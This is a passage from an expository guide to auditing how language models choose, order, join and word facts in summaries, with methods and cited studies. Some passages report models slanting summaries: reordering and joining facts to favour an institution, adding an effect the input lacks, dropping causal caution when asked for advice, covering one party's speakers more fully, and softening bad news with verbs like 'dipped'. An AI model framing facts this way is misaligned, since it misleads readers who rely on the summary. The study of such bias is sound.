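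Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

Here *S* is the summary, *X* the original source, *X*′ the changed source, and ℓ the average log-probability per token. Δ should be large if the summary reports the fact, because the change should make the summary less probable, and near zero if the summary omits it.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary covered a fact and the other omitted it. They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the method rates a random summary that omits its fact as more likely to have an omission than a random summary that covers its fact, with ties counting as half. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. With four models supplying the probabilities, AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. However, rewording the fact in the source also changed the probabilities.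 After the researchers subtracted that effect from a simpler version of the score, AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.62, so the method seems to respond largely to wording. It also needs token probabilities, which not every commercial model provides.

### Content salience maps

Counting mentions in two-sentence summaries shows what the model drops at one length. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the length to find out what a model drops first. The researchers asked for summaries of each document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, on the assumption that a model short of space gives up the least important information first. They recorded the results in a content salience map:

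CSM(*d*)[*t*, *l*] = *f*(*t*, *s*[*d*, *l*])

In this formula, *d* is a document, *t* is a topic, *l* is a length, and *s*[*d*, *l*] is the summary of *d* at length *l*. The function *f* scores from 0 to 1 how fully the summary covers the topic. The map is a table with a row for each topic and a column for each length. The map for a whole collection averages these tables, and each topic's average includes only the documents that contain that topic.

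The topics are questions such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" GPT-4o proposed them after reading summaries of different lengths, and the researchers grouped those that meant the same thing. To compute *f*, a model answers the question from the full document and splits the answer into small claims. Another model then checks which of those claims follow from the summary, and *f* is the fraction that do. For the quarterly record, one question might be how staff numbers changed, and the answer might contain three claims, that the number rose, that it was 400 and that it is now 430. A summary that says only "The company now employs 430 people" supports one of the three, so *f* is 1/3. This gives the summary partial credit, whereas a yes-or-no count would have to record either a mention or an omission.

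The study covered 13 models, the newest from 2024, including versions of Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o. It used four collections and asked 18 experts to rate how important each question was for a summary. The last column shows how well the experts agreed with one another as a rank correlation, where 1 means they put the questions in the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Collection | Documents | Questions | Agreement among experts |
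|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | 90 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Abstracts of clinical trials | 200 | 21 | 0.46 |
| Related-work sections in computational linguistics | 185 | 14 | 0.26 |
| Discussion sections in astrophysics | 106 | 13 | 0.16 |

The maps show a clear order of priority. For clinical trials, even the 10-word summaries usually covered what the study was about and which condition it treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. How common a topic was in the abstracts did not determine its priority. Only 26% of the abstracts mentioned adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts covered them fairly consistently.

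The models were also consistent across repeated runs. Each one summarised every document five times at each length, and the researchers compared which claims the five versions included. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was about 0.80 for the trial abstracts and 0.75 for the other collections. The study also reports that each model ranked the topics in almost the same order on every run, with an average correlation of 0.98. But summaries made from randomly chosen text scored 0.92, because averaging over a hundred or more documents makes nearly any method look stable.

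On average, the priorities in the models' summaries had a correlation of 0.24 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.22 for the same baseline of random text. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.35. The researchers conclude that models match human priorities only weakly, but the results vary by collection. On meeting transcripts, Mixtral, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models scored between 0.51 and 0.59, nearly as high as the experts' agreement with one another, while random text scored 0.16. On trial abstracts, GPT-4o scored 0.24, below random text at 0.31.

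Part of the reason may be that the comparison used 200-word summaries of trial abstracts that averaged 290 words, so little had to be left out. But shorter summaries matched the experts no better. The experts were also rating questions in general, and might have chosen differently if they had written the summaries themselves.

An auditor could map which facts from the quarterly record a model keeps at each length by asking for summaries of perhaps 5, 10, 20 and 40 words. A weakness is that short limits favour facts that take few words. "Revenue up 4%" fits even in the 5-word summary, but a recall may need a clause to explain it. A model could therefore leave the recall out of the shorter summaries even if it would have ranked it as important.

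### Asking the model about its choices

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* tested the much easier method of asking the model which facts are important. The models rated the same questions as the experts, on the same scale from 1 to 5. The average correlation between a model's ratings and its own summaries was 0.33, and the highest was 0.56, for GPT-4o-mini.

One question asked which significant statistical results a trial reported. All three physicians rated it 5 and the model rated it 4, but the topic's coverage in the model's summaries, converted to the same scale, was only 2.5. The opposite happened with a study's implications and recommendations, which scored 4.6 in the summaries, 3.6 in the model's ratings and 2.0 among the physicians, one of whom thought readers should work these out for themselves. GPT-4o's ratings correlated about as well with the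 experts' ratings (0.53) as with its own summaries (0.50). An auditor who relied on such ratings might find them sensible and never learn that the model's summaries did not follow them.

Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Truncation*, report a more extreme result. They wanted to shorten models' answers by removing sentences that repeated earlier ones. When they asked a model which of its own sentences were redundant, its AUROC was 0.495, which means that, given one redundant sentence and one new one, its answers would pick out the redundant one slightly less than half the time. The text contained enough information to tell them apart, since a small separate model that compares sentences by meaning did so with an AUROC of 0.988.

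This is evidence that a model can be unable to report a property of its own text that a simple tool can measure, but it is weak evidence about self-knowledge in general. The paper gives the figure in a single sentence, without the wording of the request or the number of sentences tested. Restatements were rare in the answers the researchers examined (1.9% to 4.8% of sentences in one set), so the figure may rest on few examples. The main experiments used small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones may do better.

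The task also differs from the auditor's, because judging whether a finished sentence repeats another is a reading task. The model could fail at it and still give a correct reason for leaving out the recall. Bad answers also don't prove that the network has no information about redundancy, since it could have information that doesn't affect its answers.

*Beyond Truncation* also shows why a person should read a sample of the omissions. The researchers built a tool that hid a sentence from the reader if the text already shown seemed to imply it. The tool passed all their automatic tests, but when they read 936 of the passages it had hidden, they found that 59% of the deletions had removed content or damaged the form of the answer. In a list of names, for example, the tool would hide "It is a unisex name" because the same sentence had appeared under a different name. A language model used as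 a second judge rated the missing content as recoverable in about nine out of ten of the harmful cases. Even after the researchers restricted what the tool could hide, about one deletion in ten was harmful.

### Moving the recall to the top

Suppose the auditor now moves the recall from third place to first, and it appears in 60 of the next 100 summaries, up from 35. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 38.

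The interval is far from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Because the model, request and settings were the same, the auditor can conclude that reordering this record's rows made the model mention the recall more often. To separate the effect of the recall's position from the effect of moving the other rows, the auditor can test all 24 possible orders. Generating 20 summaries for each order would give 120 summaries with the recall in each position, and the other three rows would appear equally often in each of their possible orders.

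The auditor should also check which facts the summaries mentioned less often when the recall came first. If mentions of staff fell by about 25 points, the two facts were probably competing for the same space. If mentions of the other facts didn't fall, the model fit the recall in by putting more into its two sentences. Position doesn't fully explain the omissions, because 40 of the 100 summaries still left the recall out when it came first. The auditor could next test whether format matters by changing the recall's row to "up from none to one", to match the row for staff.

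At least two internal processes could produce this rise. The model may give more weight to early rows when it reads the record, or it may work through the rows in order and run out of space before reaching the later ones.

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, ran a similar experiment on news. Ma had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three articles about abortion (one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against), with each set presented in all six possible orders. The summaries were closest in meaning to whichever article came first. Position accounted for a modest 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity scores and had no significant effect on measures of word overlap or factual support. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) also found that word overlap changed little depending on whether left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning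 articles came first. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), only 4% to 8% of summaries clearly favoured the beginning of the source over the middle.

These studies measured how similar a whole summary was to all or a large part of an article. Adding or removing a single fact could leave such a score almost unchanged, so small effects on similarity do not rule out a 25-point effect on the recall.

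Newer models are less sensitive to position when they answer questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. In English, this changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the smallest model they tested. Position may still matter in long medical records. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports an accuracy of 59.5% for facts at the best position and 37.6% at the worst, though with wide margins of error. Because a question identifies what to look for, a model that can find the recall anywhere in the record when asked about it may still leave it out of a summary.

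### Slanted selection

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, found stronger position effects in summaries of 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. They had a separate model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, then compared the result with the original speech. If nothing could be reconstructed, the summary had left the speaker out. Two Claude models covered early speakers best. The much smaller Gemma 3 and Phi-4 gave more coverage to the end of the debate and left out many speakers in the middle. GPT-5 showed the weakest effect. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not remove the bias.

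Cunningham and colleagues did not shuffle the order, whereas Ma did. Early speakers may have more important things to say, in which case a good summary would give them more space. That cannot fully explain the models' leanings, because they leaned in different directions when summarising the same debates.

After allowing for when each person spoke, the researchers also found that the Claude models covered speeches by left-of-centre parties more completely than those by other parties. The difference was mainly in how much of a speech the summaries included, and much less in how accurately they reported it, so a check for faithfulness would miss most of the difference.

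Selection can also make a text less partisan. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined web browsers' summaries of news articles. The articles supported about 83% of the summaries' sentences, and the summaries systematically toned down partisan and emotional content. Many readers would welcome this, although it could remove information, such as the anger of the people involved when that is part of the story.

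The difference between parties does not prove that the models responded to party or ideology. Left-of-centre speakers may have made more concrete proposals, or used phrases that are easier to summarise. An auditor could separate these explanations by changing the party named beside a speech, keeping its words and its place in the debate the same, and counting again.

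## Checking how facts were ordered and joined into sentences

Two summaries can mention the same facts and still leave different impressions. One may open with revenue and the other with the recall, which is a difference in document structuring. Or one may suggest that the recall caused the fall in profit, which is mostly a difference in aggregation. An auditor can see the results of both tasks in the finished text.

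### How classical systems order and join facts

The best order depends on the subject. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* gives the example of a football report, which would start with the time and place of the match and then describe the goals in sequence. A report on a baby in intensive care might put specific events in time order but arrange its larger parts by importance and keep everything about breathing together. The quarterly record has no sequence of events, so a model could keep the order of the rows, put the most striking fact first, or start with revenue, as financial reports usually do.

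*NLG vs. Templates* illustrates aggregation with five facts about a house: it is white, it is large, John owns it, it is on Sullivan Street, and it is next to the elementary school. Giving each fact its own sentence would be tedious. The aggregated version combines the first four in "John owns a large white house on Sullivan Street" and mentions the school in a second sentence.

Shaw's *Clause Aggregation Using Linguistic Knowledge* divides the ways of joining clauses into two types. Paratactic operations join clauses as equals, usually with "and", while hypotactic operations turn one clause into a modifier of another. Shaw's program, CASPER, used the simplest modifier available. It tried an adjective first, if the dictionary had one, then a prepositional phrase, then a participle, and finally a relative clause. From seven facts about a hospital patient, it described Ms Jones as "an 80 year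 old hypertensive diabetic female patient of Smith undergoing CABG" (heart bypass surgery).

These are the main operations, applied to the quarterly record:

| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| None | Revenue rose 4%. Profit fell 12%. |
| Coordination | Revenue rose 4% and profit fell 12%. |
| Coordination with a shared subject | The company recalled a product and expanded its staff to 430. |
| Coordination with an omitted verb | Revenue rose 4% and staff numbers 7.5%. |
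| Embedding | The company, which now employs 430 people, recalled a product. |
| Subordination with a connective | Revenue rose 4%, although profit fell 12%. |
| Replacement by one broader statement | Financial results were mixed. |

The last operation loses information. In the survey's example, three sentences that each give the minute and second of a goal by Sadio Mane become a single sentence stating that he scored three times in under three minutes. The reader can no longer tell when in the match he scored.

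A system also needs a basis for choosing "because" over "and". In *Performing aggregation and ellipsis using discourse structures*, Theune, Hielkema and Hendriks describe a program that writes fairy tales in Dutch. It stores each plot as a network of causes, and its document planner turns the links in that network into relations such as cause and contrast. A later module then picks a connective that fits the relation. They cite a rule that "and" may join only the items of a sequence or list, and "but" may join only contrasting statements. If the program writes that Diana left the desert because she saw Brutus, a reader can check the plot for that cause. The quarterly record contains four facts and no relations between them, so the model must have added any causal claim in a summary of it.

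### Measuring order and grouping

The auditor has already marked which facts each summary mentions. To study order and grouping, they also note where each fact first appears and in which sentence. For example, a summary might read: "Revenue rose 4% but profit fell 12%. Staff grew from 400 to 430, and the company recalled a product."

The model's text has four facts in two sentences, an average of two per sentence. In the opening sentences of physicians' discharge summaries, Shaw counted 418 facts in 121 sentences, an average of 3.5, with 12 in the longest. These averages are comparable only if the facts are of similar size, and Shaw counted a patient's age and sex as separate facts. The audit's request also fixes the number of sentences at two, so the average depends only on how many facts the model included. To measure how many facts the model tends to put in a sentence, the auditor would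 have to drop the length limit.

For order, a suitable measure is a rank correlation called Kendall's tau:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

*C* is the number of pairs of facts in the same order in the summary as in the record, and *D* is the number in the opposite order. The four facts make six pairs, and the summary above reverses only the pair of recall and staff facts, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. τ is 1 if the summary keeps the record's order and −1 if it completely reverses it. A summary with only two facts can score only 1 or −1, so pooling the pairs from all the summaries is better than averaging their scores.

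The record already has revenue and profit in their conventional places, so a model could get a high τ by following either the rows or the convention. To distinguish the two, the auditor can shuffle the rows and compare each summary with both the shuffled order and the original order. The order that gives the higher τ better describes what the model does.

For grouping, the auditor calculates a joining rate for each pair of facts *a* and *b*:

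*J*(*a*, *b*) = (summaries in which *a* and *b* share a sentence) / (summaries that mention both)

Suppose revenue and profit both appear in 68 of the 100 summaries and share a sentence in 51 of those. The joining rate is 51/68, or 75%, with a 95% interval from about 65% to 85%. Dividing by all 100 summaries would give 51%, but that figure would fall whenever the model mentioned profit less often, even if the joining rate stayed the same.

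Barzilay and Lapata treated aggregation this way in 2006, when they built a system that learned from examples whether any two database entries should share a sentence. According to Gatt and Krahmer's survey, a second step then made the answers consistent, so that if the first entry went with the second and the second with the third, all three went together.

The model puts revenue and profit in the same sentence 75% of the time, which is more often than chance would. If a summary splits three facts across two sentences, a pair picked at random shares a sentence a third of the time. With four facts, the figure is a third for an even split and a half for a split of three and one. But the model may join revenue and profit only because they are next to each other in the record. The auditor may already have the data to check this. Revenue and profit are adjacent in 12 of the 24 possible row orders,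 so 20 summaries for each order give 240 summaries made from adjacent rows and 240 from separated ones. If the joining rate is much lower in the second group, the model is largely joining whichever facts are adjacent in the record.

Joining facts into one sentence can also affect their order. The program in Shaw's *Segregatory Coordination and Ellipsis in Text Generation* sorts similar facts next to each other because it can drop repeated words only between adjacent facts. A model might likewise mention profit second because it is easy to join with revenue, not because it is the second most important fact.

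A language model can do the alignment, but it may miss facts that share a clause. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B list which of six facts each sentence expressed. It agreed with a manual check on 97.8% of 600 decisions, but in most of these the fact was plainly absent. Qwen missed 11 of the 65 facts that the manual check found, including some in sentences that put two facts into one clause. A matcher that makes this mistake will undercount joined facts, so the auditor should test it specifically on sentences that join facts.

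### Relations that the record does not contain

Another summary might include the sentence "Profit fell 12% after the company recalled a product." Both facts are correct, so a judge that checks them one at a time would pass the sentence. But most readers would conclude that the recall reduced profit, and the record does not show that, or even that the recall came first.

Aggregation typically goes wrong by joining facts in a way that implies a relation the record doesn't support. To find these errors, the auditor adds a column to the annotation. For each pair of facts that the text connects, the auditor enters the stated or implied relation and looks for support in the record. A plain list needs no support. A contrast between revenue and profit has some, since one went up and the other down, although "but" also suggests that profit normally follows revenue. The record doesn't support a claim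 that one change preceded or caused the other.

The connective does not always settle which relation a sentence expresses. "Profit fell as the company took on staff" could be about time or cause. Even "and" can mean "and then", as in Shaw's example of a train that "sounded the whistle and departed the station". Sometimes there is no connective. *DiscoTrack* (2025), a test of how well models follow relations in text, includes a passage in which the sisal boom ended and Mérida slowed. It treats the first as the cause of the second, though no connective marks the relation. "The company recalled a product. Profit fell 12%." can be read the same way. The auditor should probably count stated and implied relations separately, because annotators are likely to disagree more about the implied ones. A relation can also cross a sentence boundary, as when the second sentence begins with "However", so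 the auditor can't find every relation from the joining rate alone.

Several classifications of errors in summaries include this fault. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) lists inferring a cause missing from the source and reordering information so that it implies a different relationship. *LongNovel* (2026) includes a "temporal-to-causal" error, which presents unrelated events from different times as cause and effect. *InFi-Check* (2026) includes a "discourse link error", which reverses the logical relation between two parts. The last two papers create these errors by deliberately altering summaries, which is useful for testing a detector but does not show how often models make them unprompted.

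Joining facts can also attach a detail to the wrong one. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that expanded its equities desk in London and opened a fixed-income operation in Frankfurt. A summary saying that the bank expanded both businesses in both cities would be shorter but would wrongly place the equities desk in Frankfurt.

### "But" and "although"

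"Revenue rose but profit fell" and "Revenue rose, although profit fell" state the same facts in the same order, each in one sentence that contrasts them. Every measure so far would give the same result for both.

"Revenue rose but profit fell" and "Revenue rose, although profit fell" emphasize different facts. In the second sentence, the rise in revenue is the main clause and the fall in profit is a qualification. In the first, the two clauses are grammatically equal, but the one after "but" tends to carry the point. Adding a consequence shows the difference. "Revenue rose but profit fell, so the board cut the dividend" sounds natural. "Revenue rose, although profit fell, so the board cut the dividend" sounds odd, because the cut seems to follow from the rise in revenue. "Although revenue rose, profit fell" also emphasizes the fall in profit, by putting it in the main clause as well as at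 the end.

This could matter more to an investor than whether the two facts share a sentence. The auditor should therefore record the type of relation, which fact is in the main clause, and which comes last. If the model wrote "although profit fell" in 40 of the 51 joined sentences and "although revenue rose" in none, it would be consistently playing down the bad news without omitting either fact.

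### Fusion errors in older summarisers

In summarisation research, "sentence fusion" means merging two source sentences into one. Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, examined five neural systems that summarised news articles. Crowdworkers judged 500 fused sentences from the systems and 100 sentences from human-written summaries. On average, they marked 38.3% of the systems' sentences as unfaithful to the article, compared with 11.6% of the human-written ones. The workers' agreement was fairly low, so some of the unfaithful ratings are noise.

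The error rate depended heavily on how the system had merged the sentences:

| Method of merging | Judged faithful |
|---|---|
| Joining stretches of similar length | 82.6% |
| Joining a longer stretch to a shorter one | 69.4% |
| Replacing a name, pronoun or description with one from the other sentence | 53.1% |
| Anything else | 25.2% |

Fused sentences made up between 1% and 24% of the systems' summary sentences, compared with 32% in the human summaries. The most faithful of the five systems mostly used plain joining. The researchers suspected that another system, which chose in advance which words to copy, was combining content that did not belong together.

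When the input is text, an auditor needs a rule for what counts as a fusion. *Understanding Points of Correspondence between Sentences for Abstractive Summarization* (2020) required a fused sentence to contain at least two content words from each source sentence that were absent from the other. This rule is easy to automate but would miss heavily paraphrased fusions.

These systems predate today's language models and were much weaker, so their error rates are out of date. Simple joining may still be safer than more complex rewriting, but the 2019 results cannot establish that for a current model.

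### Evidence on current models

There is little evidence on current models. The available studies cover order and some related behaviour, but there seems to be no published count of how often models put two given facts in the same sentence, or how often they add a causal link when they do.

Giannouris and colleagues have the best evidence on order. They wrote 160 scenarios in which a person faces a decision, such as whether to choose an insurance plan. For each scenario, they gave 12 models three favourable and three unfavourable facts. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution that wanted, for instance, more people to enrol. It received the facts in the same shuffled order both times. For each pair of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the researchers scored a summary 1 if the favourable fact came first, 0 if it came second, and ½ if both first appeared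 in the same sentence.

The institutional goal raised this score by an average of 0.106. The increase was statistically significant for 11 of the 12 models, and ranged from 0.035 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0.171 for DeepSeek v4 in its reasoning mode. Selection hardly changed, since even the goal-driven summaries included nearly 99% of the facts. The facts and their input order were the same, so the change in instructions must have caused the shift. Part of it came from an instruction to use only the given facts, which appeared only in the neutral version. When the researchers removed that instruction for two small models, the effect shrank by about a quarter for one and a third for the other, but remained significant.

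One of their examples also shows facts being joined. The neutral summary of an insurance plan put the favourable fact first in six of the nine pairs. The promotional summary did so in all nine, because it moved mail-order refills ahead of the drawbacks. It also said that expensive medicines "use coinsurance, but your annual out-of-pocket max is just $8,900". The input listed these as two separate costs, and joining them with "but" makes the second sound like reassurance about the first. The summary then described the lack of ordinary out-of-network cover as "keeping your premiums low", an effect that is not in the facts. The order score does not capture either change because it treats all shared sentences alike.

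In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, business data in which two things were correlated but the evidence did not show that one caused the other. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models withheld judgement about cause and gave reasons, which Okumura calls causal caution, in 91.7% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. When asked for practical advice, they did so in only 6.7% to 18.3%. Asking the model to reconsider the causal relationships brought most of the caution back. Okumura scored whether caution was missing, and a response can leave out a warning without claiming a cause. Still, the result suggests that "Summarise this quarter" and "Explain this quarter to investors" could produce very different numbers of causal claims from the same record.

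An auditor also can't assume that repeated samples will disagree when the model invents a relation. Pawar and colleagues generated financial texts designed to cause errors, for example by placing unrelated events side by side or including similar claims that a model might merge. They sampled ten summaries of each text and grouped them by meaning. In 99% of the cases where the model had hallucinated, all ten were in one group. The true consistency could be lower, because the similarity score used for grouping may not separate two texts that differ only in "and" and "because". The figure also covers other errors, such as wrong numbers.

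For the quarterly record, the auditor can measure added causes by replacing the recall with something that has no obvious bearing on profit, such as a new company logo. If the model writes that profit fell "after" the new logo about as often as it did with the recall, it probably tends to link a fall in profit to whatever else happened. If it does so only with the recall, it is more likely drawing on what it learned in training about recalls and their costs. The causal claim might be true, but the record would still not support it.

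## Checking the choice of words and names

Suppose 70 of the 100 summaries mention the fall in profit. The verb is "dipped" in 42 of them, "fell" in 21 and "dropped" in 7. All 70 report the same change, so the auditor can compare the verbs separately from the model's choices about content and order.

### Counting the wordings of one fact

To study lexical choice, the auditor picks one fact, lists the wordings that could express it, and counts how often each appears. The list should include more than verbs, because "profit was down 12%", "a 12% fall in profit" and "lower profit" all report the decline. An auditor who searched only for verbs could overstate the share of the most common verb.

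Of the 70 summaries that mention profit, 60% use "dipped", with a 95% interval from about 49% to 71%. As with joining rates, the percentage leaves out the other 30 summaries.

Several wordings can suit the same fact. In *A Closer Look at Recent Results of Verb Selection for Data-to-Text NLG*, Chen and Yao (2019) asked crowdworkers to rate 14 verbs for describing a decline in net profits, at each of 100 percentages. Five workers rated each pairing of verb and percentage, and a verb counted as appropriate if at least four gave it the top rating. The results imply that about five of the 14 verbs were appropriate for a typical percentage. So the auditor can't treat "dropped" as a mistake just because the model rarely uses it.

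### Why token probabilities mislead

Counting takes many summaries and still leaves a wide margin. With an open model, the auditor could instead read off the probability of each possible next token, which takes one run and has no sampling error. This seems like the right place to look, since Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2020), in *The Natural Language Generation Pipeline, Neural Text Generation and Explainability*, describe word choice in neural data-to-text systems as mostly driven by these probabilities. But the probability of a token is not the probability of a wording. Here are some invented figures for the token that follows "This quarter, profit":

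| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| fell | 0.24 |
| dip | 0.20 |
| was | 0.18 |
| declined | 0.12 |
| dropped | 0.06 |
| all others | 0.20 |

An auditor who looked only at "fell" might conclude that the model is unlikely to report a decline. In fact, the probability of reporting one is spread over many wordings:

P(decline) = P(wording 1) + P(wording 2) + … 

The sum covers every wording that expresses the decline, and some of these are hard to find. The token "was" could lead to "was down 12%" or to "was up", so the auditor would have to follow each continuation. By supplying the words "This quarter, profit", the auditor has also made some of the model's choices for it, ruling out a summary that begins "A 12% fall in profit".

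A word that takes several tokens causes a different problem. Suppose the model writes "dipped" as "dip" followed by "ped", where "dip" has a probability of 0.20 and "ped" has a probability of 0.9 once "dip" is there. The probability of the whole word is 0.20 × 0.9, or 0.18, because "dip" could also have become "dips" or "dipping". Researchers often average over tokens so that long texts don't score badly for their length. For "dipped", the average (a geometric mean) is √0.18, or about 0.42, which is well above the 0.24 for "fell", even though the model is more likely to write "fell". To compare two wordings at the same point in a sentence, the auditor should therefore multiply the token probabilities rather than average them. Averaging didn't cause this problem in the omission test by Karkehabadi and colleagues, because they compared the same summary under two versions of the source.

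The temperature also affects how often the program chooses each word, so a word's share describes the model at only one temperature. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the only candidates were "dipped", "fell" and "dropped", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, then lowering the temperature to 0.5 would change their shares to 78%, 20% and 2%.

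The auditor can still use token probabilities to detect differences too small to show up in counts. The auditor can fix a sentence such as "Revenue rose 4% but profit … 12%", fill the gap with each verb in turn, and compare the probabilities of the complete sentences. The result applies only to that sentence, so counts from whole summaries are a better guide to what users will see.

### How forecasters chose their words

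A share of 60% means little without something to compare it with. The SumTime team had to work out how people use words before writing rules for a computer, and their method also works for an audit.

In *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases*, Reiter and Sripada used 1,119 forecasts by five meteorologists and the simulated wind data the forecasts were based on. A program broke each wind statement into phrases and looked for the data entry with a matching speed and direction. It matched 2,539 phrases, and Reiter and Sripada took the time of each matching entry as what the forecaster meant by a time phrase such as "by midday". For phrases with a clear meaning, such as "by midnight", the program found the expected time in 86% of cases, so some of the apparent variation among forecasters comes from bad matches.

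The forecasters agreed about "by midday", which matched 1200 in 191 of 239 cases, but differed over "by evening". For four of the five forecasters combined, "by evening" matched 1800 more often than midnight, by 75 to 30, but for the fifth it matched midnight 80 times. A developer who pooled the counts from all five would find 110 matches for midnight and only 77 for 1800, and would conclude that the phrase usually meant midnight.

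An auditor can apply the same method to a language model by giving it many wind tables and recording the times for which it writes "by evening". This reverses the earlier count, which fixed the fact and compared the words. Both counts matter, because a model that always writes "by evening" for 1800 might also write it for midnight, and a reader who sees only the phrase couldn't tell which time was meant.

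Reiter and Sripada also tried to predict whether a forecaster would describe a weakening wind as "decreasing", "easing" or "falling". Rules based mainly on the data were wrong 25% of the time, compared with 33% for always guessing "easing". Neighbouring words seemed to help about as much as the data. Before the word "variable", one forecaster wrote "easing" all 19 times, while another wrote "falling" 61 times out of 64. Some of the rules depended on the date, which suggests that forecasters changed their habits over time. The size of the change in the wind was one influence among several, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the 12% figure explains the verb in the profit summaries.

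Reiter and colleagues found in 2005 that forecast users preferred SumTime's texts to those written by human forecasters, partly because of the choice of words. SumTime avoided phrases that forecasters used in different ways. The researchers thought this might be the first evaluation to find computer-generated texts better than human ones.

People outside forecasting also disagree about words. Reiter and Sripada (2002), in *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, asked 21 university staff and postgraduates which of several imaginary people "knows Java", a programming language. Everyone said yes to the person who could write complex programs and no to the one who had only heard of the language. For a person who could write programs with loops but only within a single class (a basic unit of a Java program), 13 said yes. Annotators will probably also disagree about whether "dipped" suits a 12% decline,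 so the auditor should ask several and report how many gave each answer.

### Does "dipped" fit a 12% decline?

Financial journalism offers a more relevant comparison for the quarterly record. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Verb Selection for Data-to-Text Generation*, extracted 21,766 pairs of a verb and a percentage change from *Wall Street Journal* stories of 1987 to 1989. These are their figures for four of the verbs:

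| Verb | Median decline | Middle half of uses |
|---|---|---|
| dip | 6.85% | 3.75% to 10.25% |
| fall | 8.9% | 4.18% to 24% |
| drop | 10% | 5.47% to 26% |
| plunge | 34.05% | 15.08% to 58% |

A decline of 12% is outside the middle half for "dip" but inside it for "fall" and "drop". Zhang and colleagues describe a system at Thomson Reuters that picks at random among the verbs whose middle half includes the change, so with these figures it would never have used "dipped" for 12%. That rule is stricter than the journalists' usage. A quarter of their dips were larger than 10.25%, so "dip" doesn't exclude a moderate decline, although it suggests a small one.

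Zhang and colleagues preferred to estimate how likely each verb is for a given change, using Bayes' rule:

P(verb | change) = P(verb) × P(change | verb) / P(change)

A verb can score well because it is common overall, P(verb), or because it is typical of changes of that size, P(change | verb). Chen and Yao found that overall frequency accounted for nearly all of the systems' performance. They scored each system by the position of the journalist's verb in its ranking, giving 1 if it came first, ½ if it came second, and so on. For declines, ranking the verbs by overall frequency alone scored 68.3% on average, and the best fitted model scored 68.6%. Journalists mostly wrote "fell" whatever the percentage, and "dip" was not among their ten most common verbs for a decline. The summaries' 60% is therefore unusual by that newspaper's standards, though the newspaper's usage is now nearly forty years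 old.

Choosing "dipped" over "fell" can change what a summary reports, depending on the rest of the sentence. Edmonds and Hirst, in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, represent near-synonyms as a shared core meaning plus explicit differences. Both verbs mean "went down", but "dipped" adds that the decline was small and perhaps brief. In "Profit dipped 12%", the reader has the figure and can ignore the suggestion that the decline was small. "Profit dipped this quarter" gives no figure, so a reader used to the *Journal*'s usage would expect a decline of about 7%. Here the choice of verb changes the content, although wording and content don't always separate this clearly. In either sentence, "dipped" also hints that profit will soon recover, which nothing in the record supports.

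The auditor should therefore count the sentences that give the figure separately from those that don't. If 12 of the 42 summaries with "dipped" leave out the 12% figure, those 12 have a content problem because they omit the size of the decline and use a word that understates it. The other 30 include the figure, so "dipped" is at most a problem of tone there.

To find out whether the verb depends on the figure, the auditor can change the decline to 3% and then to 40%, keeping everything else the same. If about 60% of the mentions still use "dipped" when the decline is 40%, the model's use of the word doesn't depend on the size of the change, but readers will still take it to mean a small decline. If "dipped" disappears at 40%, the model does distinguish sizes and is treating 12% as small. In Reiter's scheme, the fault, if it is one, would then be in data interpretation, where a system works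 out what a number means for the user, so a better list of verbs wouldn't fix it.

To check whether the model softens bad news in particular, the auditor could replace the 12% fall in profit with a 12% rise. "Jumped" would be a strong word for that rise, because about three quarters of the jumps in the *Journal* were 12.53% or more. A model that writes "jumped" for the rise and "dipped" for the fall makes the company look better, even though its numbers are correct.

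These checks don't measure what readers understand. Zhang and colleagues warn that imitating journalists' verbs is not the same as communicating with readers, who probably vary more than journalists do. The auditor could test readers' understanding by deleting the percentage from a few summaries and asking people to guess it.

### Words that models overuse

A habit like "dipped" is invisible in a single summary, where the word may be perfectly reasonable. The best-known cases come from scientific writing. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. These are the uses per million words for three of them:

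| Word | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 |

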